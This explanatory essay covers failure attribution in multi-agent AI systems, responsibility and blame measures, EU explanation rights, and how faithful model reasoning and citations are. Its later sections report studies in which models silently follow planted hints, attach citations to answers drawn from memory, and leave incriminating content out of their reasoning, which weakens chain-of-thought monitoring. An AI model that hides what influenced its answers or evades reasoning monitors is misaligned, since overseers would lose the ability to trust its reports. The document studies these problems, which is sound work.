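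All the figures in the table also come from tests in which the diagnosing model had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full trace fell to 59.1% for the component and 26.1% for the step. Early errors were the hardest to find, at least in Magentic-One, a system in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team of agents. The diagnosing model found 8% of the failing steps that occurred in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as a badly divided task, may not show until much later.

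Failures are also hard to trace because both human annotators and models disagree about the labels. Before discussing their differences, Chen and colleagues' three annotators reached an agreement of 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *ReCast* (2026) used three strong models to label 1,496 failed runs. All three models chose the same root cause in 766 runs, about half, and 384 runs went to human reviewers because the votes produced no majority.

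*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have more than one valid explanation. Three experts independently marked every faulty step in 289 runs, and they disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. Many of these disagreements come from different ideas of how the system should have done the task. For example, one expert may expect the agents to search the web first, while another may accept starting with code. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a user wanted somewhere within a five-minute walk and the result didn't meet that condition. The orchestrator may have failed to pass the condition on properly, or the web-searching agent may have ignored it.

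From this, In and colleagues conclude that models only appear bad at attribution because benchmarks accept a single answer, which is probably too generous to the models. Canale and Soulis accept any correction that works, and the best of the 13 models they tested, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points on 62 failures. Unaided restarts succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, so there was room for a gain of about 96 points. For five of the failures, no model produced a correction that worked. Some of the shortfall may not reflect bad diagnosis, because the small models that had to finish the job could make new mistakes after a good correction. But the shortfall seems too large to blame entirely on how benchmarks mark answers.

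A benchmark with a single right answer can also overstate a model's ability. Canale and Soulis cite work by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step as the decisive one was correct 67% to 96% of the time on some existing tests. The accuracy of this strategy fell to near chance on failures where a replay could confirm the decisive step. In *ReplayRCA* itself, forcing a strong model to make its correction at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

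Zheng and colleagues suggest that models may also score low because they encode more about a failure than appears in their answers. They studied seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, much smaller than the commercial models in the table above. For each model they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activations at each step to estimate whether that step is the failing one. On short runs, the probes found the failing step 37% to 48% of the time, while the models' own answers were right 11% to 24% of the time with the best of three ways of asking. On long runs, the probes were right 18% to 29% of the time and the answers 4% to 18%.

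The comparison favours the probes, because they learned from labelled runs in the same benchmark and the models did not. A probe could gain some accuracy by learning where in a run failures tend to occur. Zheng and colleagues also strengthened the link between the parts of a model that attend to the failing step and the parts that write its answer. This raised the models' own accuracy on short runs to between 22% and 38%, which is better evidence that some of the information was present in the models but unused. They could do this only with open models, so it is unclear how far the finding applies to commercial ones.

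### When several components are at fault

The definitions above name one step, even when the failure needed two. In the run with the policy checker, the index and the checker both had to fail, and the blender caption was a similar case. Choosing the earliest mistake gives a benchmark a single answer to score, but the other mistakes were just as necessary to the failure.

Correcting one step at a time can also find no cause at all. Suppose there is no checker, the index returns the withdrawn two-year rule, and the credit bureau has confused the applicant with somebody who doesn't repay loans. Either error is enough for a refusal, so correcting only one doesn't change the outcome, and neither step counts as decisive. Zhang and colleagues' original wording avoids this by assuming that every step after the corrected one is also done correctly. But then the bureau gets all the blame, only because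 C's code fetches the score before it searches the index.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to grade contributions like these. They count a component's action as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some set of other changes. Let k be the smallest number of other changes needed before that happens. The *degree of responsibility* is then

1/(k + 1)

and it is 0 for anything that is not a cause. In the example with the bureau, the search becomes decisive once somebody has corrected the score, so k = 1 and its degree is 1/2. The bureau's is also 1/2. In the earlier run, correcting either the index or the checker would have been enough by itself, so k = 0 and both have a degree of 1.

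Suppose C replaces A's model with a committee of five models that decides by majority, and the committee wrongly refuses a loan by 3 votes to 2. The applicant would have got her loan if any one of the three models that voted to refuse had voted to approve, so each of them has k = 0 and a degree of 1. The two that voted to approve have a degree of 0.

If the committee refuses by 5 votes to 0, changing one vote does not change the outcome. A member's vote becomes decisive only if two others switch first, making the vote 3 to 2. So k = 2, and each member's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

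These degrees measure how close the outcome came to depending on each component. Chockler and Halpern point out that this is useful to a designer, because if a part has a degree of 1 for some good outcome, its failure alone would prevent that outcome. The degrees add up to 3 in the first vote and to 5/3 in the second, rather than to 1, so a court could not use them directly to divide damages among suppliers.

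Degrees of responsibility also depend on what one counts as a component. If the five members are copies of A's model with different prompts, counting their votes separately gives each prompt a degree of 1/3. But a single change to the model might have changed all five votes, in which case the model has a degree of 1. Because models tend to share mistakes, a committee can look far more redundant than it is. The order of events matters too, as Chockler and Halpern show with two children who throw stones at a bottle. If we know only that both threw accurately and the bottle broke, each child has a degree of 1/2. Once we know whose stone arrived first, the other child's throw is no longer a cause. In a composed system, a trace has to supply that sort of detail.

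Chockler and Halpern's measure has some support as an account of how people assign responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility to members of a group. The measure predicted their answers better than a simple test of whether each member's action changed the outcome.

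Calculating the degrees for a real system could take a lot of work. If each of six parts is either corrected or left alone, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and replaying each one five times to allow for chance takes 320 runs. C could do that for an important case. But the failures in *ReplayRCA* average 66 steps, which is too many to try every combination of corrections. Engineers would first have to narrow the list to a few suspects, and the imperfect attribution methods are good enough for that.

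### Cause, blame and liability

A component can have a high degree of responsibility without having done anything wrong. In the original refusal, the applicant would have got her loan if A's model had ignored its instructions and written an approval, so the model's action has a degree of 1, just like the search. Yet the model did what C asked of it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of cause that takes account of what is normal, as people do when they judge causes. It was normal for the model to apply the rule in the prompt, but not for the index to return a withdrawn policy. To make that distinction, an investigator needs to know what each component was meant to do, which a record of the run may not show.

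In *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016) use an example to separate the questions of what caused a failure, who is responsible and who is liable. Somebody leaves a cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase and returns to find the vase broken. The robot's log might record a collision at an odd moment, but the robot may have hit either the vase or a cat that then jumped into the vase. Even if the robot hit the vase, the owner may have used it in a room it was not meant for, the manufacturer may have left out a way of detecting vases, or a supplier may have delivered a faulty module. Kacianka and colleagues want software to use the logs to list possible causes and suspects, and they accept that sometimes the best answer will be that nobody knows.

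Blame depends on what somebody knew as well as on what they caused. Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of blame* for an action as its expected degree of responsibility, given what the person believed beforehand. If Pr(s) is the probability that the person gave to situation s, and dr(s) is the degree of responsibility that the action would have in s, then

degree of blame = Σ Pr(s) · dr(s)

with the sum taken over all the situations the person thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet, but none of them knows which. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten rifles equally likely to hold it, every one of them has a degree of blame of 1/10.

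Suppose C's engineers thought in March that the rebuild had a 2% chance of losing the mark on withdrawn policies and so causing a wrongful refusal. Their degree of blame is then 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, although their action was certainly a cause. But a test with one invented applicant would have revealed the fault, and if they had seen that result and put the new index into service anyway, their degree of blame would have been close to 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same problem with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing of a well-documented side effect. The doctor's blame is 0 given what he knew, but high given what he should have known. The patient's lawyer would argue that what the doctor should have known is what counts, and the loan applicant's lawyer would say the same about the test that C didn't run.

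This calculation depends on what an agent believes, so it makes sense only for the people and companies that build, choose and connect components, and not for a component such as an index. It also doesn't settle whether they acted immorally. Chockler and Halpern say their definitions leave out intentions and the other options the agent had, both of which matter to a moral judgement.

Legal liability is a separate question, and Kacianka and colleagues think people will always have to judge it themselves. The trace might show that C's index caused the refusal, and C's records might show that its engineers should have tested the rebuild. The applicant could still have a claim against D because D is the bank that turned her down, even though it wrote the correct policy and supplied none of the parts that failed.

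## At which level should a composed system be explained?

The applicant whom bank D turned down, company C's engineers and a regulator could each ask why the loan assistant refused her, but no single answer would serve them all. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, the review of social science mentioned earlier, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else. The applicant wants to know why the bank refused her when it approved others. C's engineers want to know why the search returned the two-year rule after the March rebuild but not before. Both questions are about the same letter, but their answers describe different parts of the system.

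An explanation can describe the computation inside a model, the inputs and outputs of one component, the interaction that a trace records, or the rules and choices of the organisations involved.

### Four accounts of one refusal

An explanation of what happens inside A's model would describe its *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt. A researcher might find that some activations represent the applicant's eighteen months in her job, others represent the required two years, and a comparison of the two makes a refusal more likely. Only A could produce this explanation, because only A can see inside the model. Even a complete and correct explanation would show only that the model had compared two numbers properly.

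C's engineers can explain one component by its inputs and outputs by changing one part of the prompt at a time and keeping the rest fixed. The model approves the loan if they change eighteen months to twenty-four, or if they replace the two-year rule with the one-year rule. From this they learn that the model follows whatever rule it receives. If they tested the index in the same way, they would see it return the two-year rule, but only someone who knew the current policy would recognise that as a fault.

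The trace shows how the wrong rule passed from the search into the prompt and then into the letter, but not why the index still contained it.

The reason is what the organisations did, especially C's decision to put the March rebuild into service without testing it. Suppose also that D's contract didn't require a test, and that D had decided to send refusals without anyone reading them. An investigator would find all this in contracts, policy records and change logs rather than in the trace.

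| Who asks | What they can do | What they need to know | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's engineer | Repair the index | Which passage the search returned, and from which build | Trace and C's build records |
| D's loan officer | Reverse the refusal | The rule the system applied and the rule in force | Trace and D's policy |
| Regulator | Order a review of other refusals | How many refusals used the old rule, and who should have tested the rebuild | Many traces, contracts and change logs |
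| Applicant | Contest the refusal | The facts and the rule that decided her case, and where to object | D's answer to her, based on the trace and its policy |

None of the people in the table needs the computation inside A's model. They all need some information from the trace, but the trace alone is not enough, because the fault appears only when someone compares what the system did with what the bank meant it to do.

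### A test for choosing the level

The table suggests that the right level of explanation for a person meets two conditions. A change at that level would have altered the outcome, and the person can use or contest an explanation given at that level. Even if accurate, an account of how the credit bureau calculates its scores fails the first condition, because the applicant's score was already good and improving it would have changed nothing. An account of A's activations fails the second for the applicant, who can neither inspect nor change them.

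The first condition needs a limit, however. A's engineers could have changed the outcome by training their model to ignore the rule in the prompt, but the model would then ignore correct rules too. The change therefore has to be one that the builders would want to keep for other cases.

In the second condition, "can use" has to mean that the applicant could use the explanation if she had it, since she can't contest a rule that nobody has shown her. Otherwise a bank could make an explanation irrelevant by withholding it.

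The test depends on what would have happened after a change, so it has the same difficulties with replay as tracing a failure to one component. It can also pick out more than one level for the same person. For example, a loan officer who can change procedures could reverse this refusal and also require a person to read future refusals.

### A bias that every customer inherits

Sometimes the useful explanation is inside the model. Suppose A's model rates applicants' written explanations of employment gaps, and rates them slightly lower when the writer seems not to be a native speaker. Twenty banks use the model for this purpose. Their policies are lawful and up to date, their indexes work, and the judgement in each trace looks reasonable.

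Suppose the bias lowers the approval rate of non-native speakers from 80% to 78%, the two groups are otherwise alike, and each bank has 500 applicants from each group. By the earlier formula for comparing two pass rates, the 2-point gap at one bank has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so no bank could distinguish it from chance using only its own records. Combining the twenty banks' records gives 10,000 applicants in each group and reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points. The gap is then roughly three and a half times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. Only someone with access to records from many products could therefore detect the bias.

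A bank could not remove this bias by repairing its index or policies. It could hide the written explanations from the model, but it would lose useful information, and the other nineteen banks would have to do the same. Only a change to A's model would correct the bias at every bank, so the people who can use a model-level explanation are A's engineers and any authority with power over A.

Tests of inputs and outputs are still useful. A could establish the bias with far fewer cases by giving the model pairs of applications that differ only in how fluent the English is. But A might not be able to tell from the results whether the model was reacting to grammatical mistakes or guessing where the applicant came from. If the model was guessing origin and A trained it to overlook mistakes, the bias could survive in applications with perfect grammar.

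An explanation that is right for one product may be wrong for another. In their 2021 report on foundation models, Bommasani and colleagues discussed this as a problem of "one model, many models". Adaptation turns a single foundation model into many models that do different tasks in different ways. They left open how much these models have in common internally. The possibilities range from a few general mechanisms that produce the behaviour on every task to something more like a collection of separate specialists.

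An explanation of the bias in loan applications probably also holds for a product that screens job applicants if the mechanisms are general, but if they are specialised, someone has to investigate the second product separately. Since a prompt alone can adapt a model, even the twenty banks' products may not have the bias to the same degree. A would have to check its explanation in a sample of its customers' products, which it usually can't see.

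### What research can see inside a model

Explaining such a bias from inside the model is still difficult. In *Explainability of Large Language Models*, Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) divide the research into *mechanistic interpretability*, which studies a model's inner workings, and *local explainability*, which tries to explain a particular output, for example by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. They consider both to be at an early stage and write that people generally still don't understand how these models arrive at their predictions. Asking a model to reason step by step produces a readable explanation, but it is unclear whether that explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer.

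Researchers can do more when they look for something specific. Zheng and colleagues, for example, searched models' activations for signs of the failing step in a run. A could use similar methods to test whether its model's activations represent a writer's first language, and whether changing those activations alters the approval rate. This would be useful to A, although Zheng and colleagues worked only with small open models.

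This kind of research doesn't yet cover whole systems. Zheng and colleagues looked inside models that were reading the record of a failure, not the models that had failed. Even a perfect account of A's model would begin with the prompt, which already contained the two-year rule, so it could not explain why the rule was there. An investigator would have to combine that account with a trace and C's records.

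One form of explanation in Atakishiyev and colleagues' survey does cross an interface. They cite work that counts retrieval as a way of explaining an output, since the retrieved passage is evidence for the answer. In the loan case, a letter that quoted the passage would have let a loan officer spot the old rule at once, but it would not have helped a reader who didn't know the bank had withdrawn that rule.

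### A limit on complete explanations

Better research may not remove every obstacle to explanation. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that no AI system can at once work in a complex environment, perform well, and have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful.

The proof needs an exact definition of each condition. An explanation is *completely faithful* if a program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. A system performs well if it gives a high probability to the task's correct outputs. Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with shortness, reasoning that nobody can understand an explanation that is too long to read. They measure complexity by the *conditional Kolmogorov complexity* C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces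 the correct output y from the input x.

Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the system gives to y. Let |e| be the number of characters in a completely faithful explanation of how the system responds to x, and L the maximum number of bits needed to store one character, which is 7 for plain English text. Then, measured in bits,

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L|e| + 2 log₂(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on the system, the input or the output. The same relation holds on average over all the cases the system meets.

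The inequality makes sense if we think of an explanation as a way to compress files. Someone who has a completely faithful explanation knows the probability of every output, and can use short codes for likely outputs and long codes for unlikely ones. The code for y takes about −log₂ Q(y | x) bits. The explanation and the code together amount to a program that produces y from x, so together they must be at least as long as the shortest such program, apart from some overhead. If the system performs well, the code is short, so the explanation has to be long when the task is complex.

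Suzuki and Wang define a system so broadly that their result covers a whole composed product as well as a single model. It also applies to explanations of a system's internal states, because one can count those states as part of the output, so looking inside the model doesn't avoid the limit.

The inequality is less restrictive for the loan assistant than the four conditions suggest. A very short program can print "yes" or "no", so the inequality requires almost nothing of an explanation for a bare decision. A program can also produce a letter by containing it word for word, so C(y | x) is never much more than the length of the letter. The inequality therefore can't require an explanation of one response to be much longer than the response itself, and someone who can read a one-page letter can read a one-page explanation. The shortest faithful explanation may be far longer, but this proof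 doesn't establish that.

The result is more restrictive for long outputs and for one explanation of everything a system does. Such an explanation of the loan assistant would have to account for thousands of different letters, which together can be very complex. A regulator who demanded that it be both complete and readable would probably be asking for something impossible.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people should usually give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use. This is sensible, but their theorem gives no method for choosing those parts, and they leave the study of partly faithful explanations to future work. The test above is one way to choose. An explanation can be incomplete without being false. "The system applied a two-year rule, and you have been in your job for eighteen months" leaves out nearly everything about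 the system, but both statements are true. A bank can therefore use the theorem to justify leaving things out, but not to justify giving an applicant a reason that played no part in the decision.

Another option is to simplify the task. Suzuki and Wang accept that complete faithfulness may be possible where a simpler model is good enough. C could move the decision from the language model to ordinary code, which would approve anyone with at least twelve months in the same job and a score above some threshold. The language model would only write the letter. A single sentence would then explain the decision completely. D would lose the ability to consider an applicant's reasons for a gap in employment. The code could still go out of date, but any loan officer could compare its one line with the current policy.

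### What the Court of Justice requires

European law gives affected people a right to some of this information. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from making decisions solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 lets a person subject to such an automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has interpreted these rights in two cases about credit checks. In both, one company assessed a person and another refused her.

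The CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete what she said was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her credit score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

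The CJEU ruled that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which the lender "draws strongly". The German court had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The CJEU was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The bureau would then owe no explanation, and the lender might owe one but be unable to give it, because lenders generally don't have the necessary information. Treating the score as a decision placed the duty to explain on the bureau, which could fulfil it.

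This reasoning suits composed systems well, but it doesn't make every upstream component a decision-maker. The CJEU required the score to play a determining role. In the loan example, the applicant's score was good and the two-year rule led to the refusal, so an explanation of the score wouldn't help her understand the refusal. The judgment also concerned a value calculated from someone's personal data, and it would be hard to justify applying it to an index that returned the wrong policy.

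D's own refusal would be an automated decision if nobody at the bank reviewed it. If a loan officer signed every letter but almost always followed the draft, the SCHUFA reasoning suggests that the draft itself might count as a decision, though that would extend the ruling beyond credit scores.

The second case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), she was refused even though her credit score was good.

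The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, says the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* adds that a full description of every step isn't either. D therefore probably couldn't satisfy the law by sending the applicant a complete trace.

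These requirements are compatible with Suzuki and Wang's theorem because the CJEU asks for a selection that a person can understand rather than a complete account. The words "actually applied" still require the selection to be true.

However, telling an applicant how different data would have changed the result can mislead her. D could truthfully write, "The system would have approved your loan if you had been in your job for two years." She might then wait six months for a loan that the bank's policy already allows. The statement describes a change in her data under the same rule, so she can't tell from it that the rule is wrong. D would also have to tell her which rule the system applied, ideally with its date, so that she or a loan officer could compare it with the current policy. The duty to describe the principles actually applied arguably includes identifying the rule.

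Companies can't avoid these duties just by claiming trade secrecy. The CJEU requires them to give the allegedly secret information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. This helps an applicant when a supplier holds the relevant facts but doesn't want to disclose them, though not when nobody recorded which build of the index was in use.

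### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act separately gives a person the right to ask a deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and of the main elements of a decision (*Article 86*, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). The right applies when the deployer bases that decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

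This wording mostly concerns the organisation's procedure and the interaction between its parts, and hardly concerns the computation inside a model. It applies to the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, except for one category. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing associations, notes that the list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The list would therefore probably cover the loan assistant.

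Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. If the assistant refused the applicant without human involvement, she would normally rely on the GDPR. Article 86 matters more when a person really takes part in the decision, because the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may then not apply. An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the GDPR right may limit Article 86's practical effect.

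BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, goes further in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that the standard from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* should also apply to Article 86, and that an explanation must let people recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it. It also wants deployers to explain decisions covered by Article 86 without being asked. The argument about complaints is strong, because a right to complain is of little use to someone who can't tell what went wrong. But BEUC is campaigning for an interpretation, and the text of Article 86 doesn't spell out these duties.

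Later amendments complicate the date on which Article 86 applies. Austria's social affairs ministry gave the date as 2 August 2026 in a consumer manual (Sozialministerium, 2025). The EU then adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published in July 2026. Its final text (Council of the EU, 2026) postpones the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, but doesn't amend Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026.

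Article 86 already formally applies, but it probably has little effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet. An applicant could argue that Article 86 covers any system listed in Annex III, but she would be relying on untidy drafting.

Many existing systems may be exempt even after December 2027. The Council of the EU's text applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly from that date. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a commentary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that a supplier can also keep selling units of the same type and model as long as the design stays the same. If C had launched the loan assistant in 2026, it could therefore sell the same design to other banks in 2028 without their applicants gaining this right. C and those applicants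 might well disagree about whether replacing A's model with a newer one was a significant change.

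## Are the messages between components a trustworthy explanation?

When a company has to explain what its system did, the easiest material to use is the messages between the system's components. C can log every message in the loan assistant, and a loan officer can read the log without knowing how a neural network works. A single model that turned the application straight into a letter would leave no comparable record. Building a product from several models therefore arguably makes it more transparent.

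*Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022) argued early on that connecting pretrained models through language, with no further training, gives even non-experts an "interpretable window" into the system's behaviour. To caption a photograph, an image model picks the most likely places and objects from fixed lists, and a template puts those words into a prompt. GPT-3 then writes several captions, and the image model chooses the one that best matches the picture.

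*Process supervision*, rating each step of a model's written reasoning rather than only its final answer, is based on a similar hope. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Lightman and colleagues in which this worked better for mathematics than rating final answers. But checking that every step is right doesn't show that the model used those steps to reach its answer.

Messages between models have one advantage over a single model's written reasoning. A model that writes out its reasoning can still see the original question, so its answer may not be based on what it wrote. If a second model receives only the message, the log contains everything it used apart from its training. Engineers often give up this advantage to gain accuracy, as when Bu and colleagues repaired chains of calls by giving later stages the original problem. Even a complete log doesn't explain why the first model sent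 the message.

### Does written reasoning mention what changed the answer?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They asked a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

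Young repeated the experiment on 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases a model switched to the answer a written hint suggested, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. Models acknowledged 79.4% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. The 35.5% figure matters most for composed systems because they routinely show a model its own earlier output.

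The overall level of faithfulness is uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* also failed to reproduce Anthropic's figure in experiments that an automated research system from Redwood Research ran on 30 models. When Claude 3 Opus judged DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the result came close to Anthropic's, but the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same transcripts far more faithful. These percentages therefore mean little unless we know which judge was used.

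Comparisons within one experiment are more useful. Anthropic had reported in its documentation for some recent models that they hardly used such hints any more, but in the Redwood experiments all 30 models still followed some of them. All 30 were also less likely to acknowledge a correct hint than a wrong one, by a median of 34 points, or 19 after the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints often and rarely mentioned them. However, for these and the newest Claude and Gemini models, the judge could read only a summary of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions of the hints.

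Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions without them. The newest models may be even harder to check. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have raised concerns about monitoring their latest models' reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

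C might not see the reasoning at all. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models return only summaries of it to customers, so C's log could contain a summary that C cannot check for accuracy. Often the next component doesn't receive even the summary, only the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the answers of the same 12 models for words related to the hint.

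| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The search terms included common words such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear in long reasoning by chance, so the real gap may be smaller. But none of the 819 answers in which GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, followed a hint contained any of the search terms. The omission needn't be deceptive, since a short answer leaves most things out, but a checker that reads only answers will still miss most of these influences.

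Self-explanations do contain useful information, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its decisions in similar cases. In one task, a model judges from a short description whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A second model then predicts what the first would decide about someone who differs in one or two details, once with the explanation and once without it. If a₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it, the score is

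(a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

The score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that an explanation delivers. An explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 86% scores 0.06/0.20 = 30%. The 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations of their own decisions also helped more than stronger outside models' explanations of the same decisions, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that an outsider lacks.

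But depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. C's engineers could reasonably use such explanations for a first guess about how A's model treats applicants, but not to determine why it refused a particular applicant.

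### Does a citation show where an answer came from?

A citation looks easier to check than reasoning because it points to a document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation *correct* if the passage supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the passage also helped cause the model to write it. A citation is correct but not faithful when, for example, a model writes a fact it learned in training and then attaches a passage that happens to agree.

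An obvious way to test whether a model used a cited passage is to remove the passage and ask again. If the answer changes, the passage mattered, but if it doesn't, we learn little, because another passage may contain the same fact, or the model may have known the fact but relied on the passage anyway. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tried removing one passage at a time with six open models of up to 14 billion parameters. The test scored only 0.54 to 0.67 at distinguishing answers based on memory from answers based on the passages, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

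To tell whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or the model's memory, Abbas and colleagues replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They labelled an answer as coming from the passages if it gave the false fact and from memory if it gave the original. The share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest model to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. For the four models that usually cited sources, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory still carried a citation.

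These rates depend on how far the new date is from the original. For one model, the share of answers from memory was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that normally relies on its passages may reject an obviously absurd date, and a model that first answered from memory may follow the altered passage. The method shows which source the model follows when the two disagree, which may not be the source it used when they agreed.

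Abbas and colleagues also found that software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at spotting answers the models gave from memory. The software was at fault, because the altered passages in this experiment contradicted every such answer and a perfect checker would have caught them all. Abbas and colleagues instead blame the models' habit of choosing citations that agree with what they have written. That is a good explanation for ordinary use, where even a perfect checker would accept a citation that was correct but unfaithful.

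In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested how easily a model's citation can be moved from one document to another. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that was also in the prompt, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary. This kind of change moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

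Khan and Bhuyan's experiment shows that a few matching words can determine which passage a model cites. Their conclusion that roughly one citation in seven on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful goes too far, because the figure describes prompts they had tampered with. The original answer about Heath Ledger may well have come from the article it cited.

In the loan assistant, answers from memory are less of a worry, because A's model could hardly have learned the bank's internal policies in training. If the refusal letter had cited the two-year rule, the citation would probably have been both correct and faithful, but it would still have pointed to a withdrawn document.

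### What does a message lose on the way?

A message can also lose the sender's meaning or uncertainty before another model reads it. In the captioning system that Zeng and colleagues built, the image model gives each object a score, but the prompt contains only the names of the top few, after the words "I think there might be". A programmer wrote that phrase in advance for every picture, so it expresses the same doubt whether the image model is nearly certain or scores one object barely above another. The labels also leave out details such as the colour of a shirt, a facial expression or where objects stand relative to one another.

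A readable message may not matter to the result. Zeng and colleagues also had a language model caption pictures from articles, giving it the article's text and a list of objects in the picture. They report that it did comparably well with the text alone. Someone reading the log would see a sensible path from picture to object list to caption, even though the list had contributed little. When the researchers added a correct description of the picture, the captions' similarity score against the real ones rose from 38.9 to 93.8, so a more informative message would have mattered greatly.

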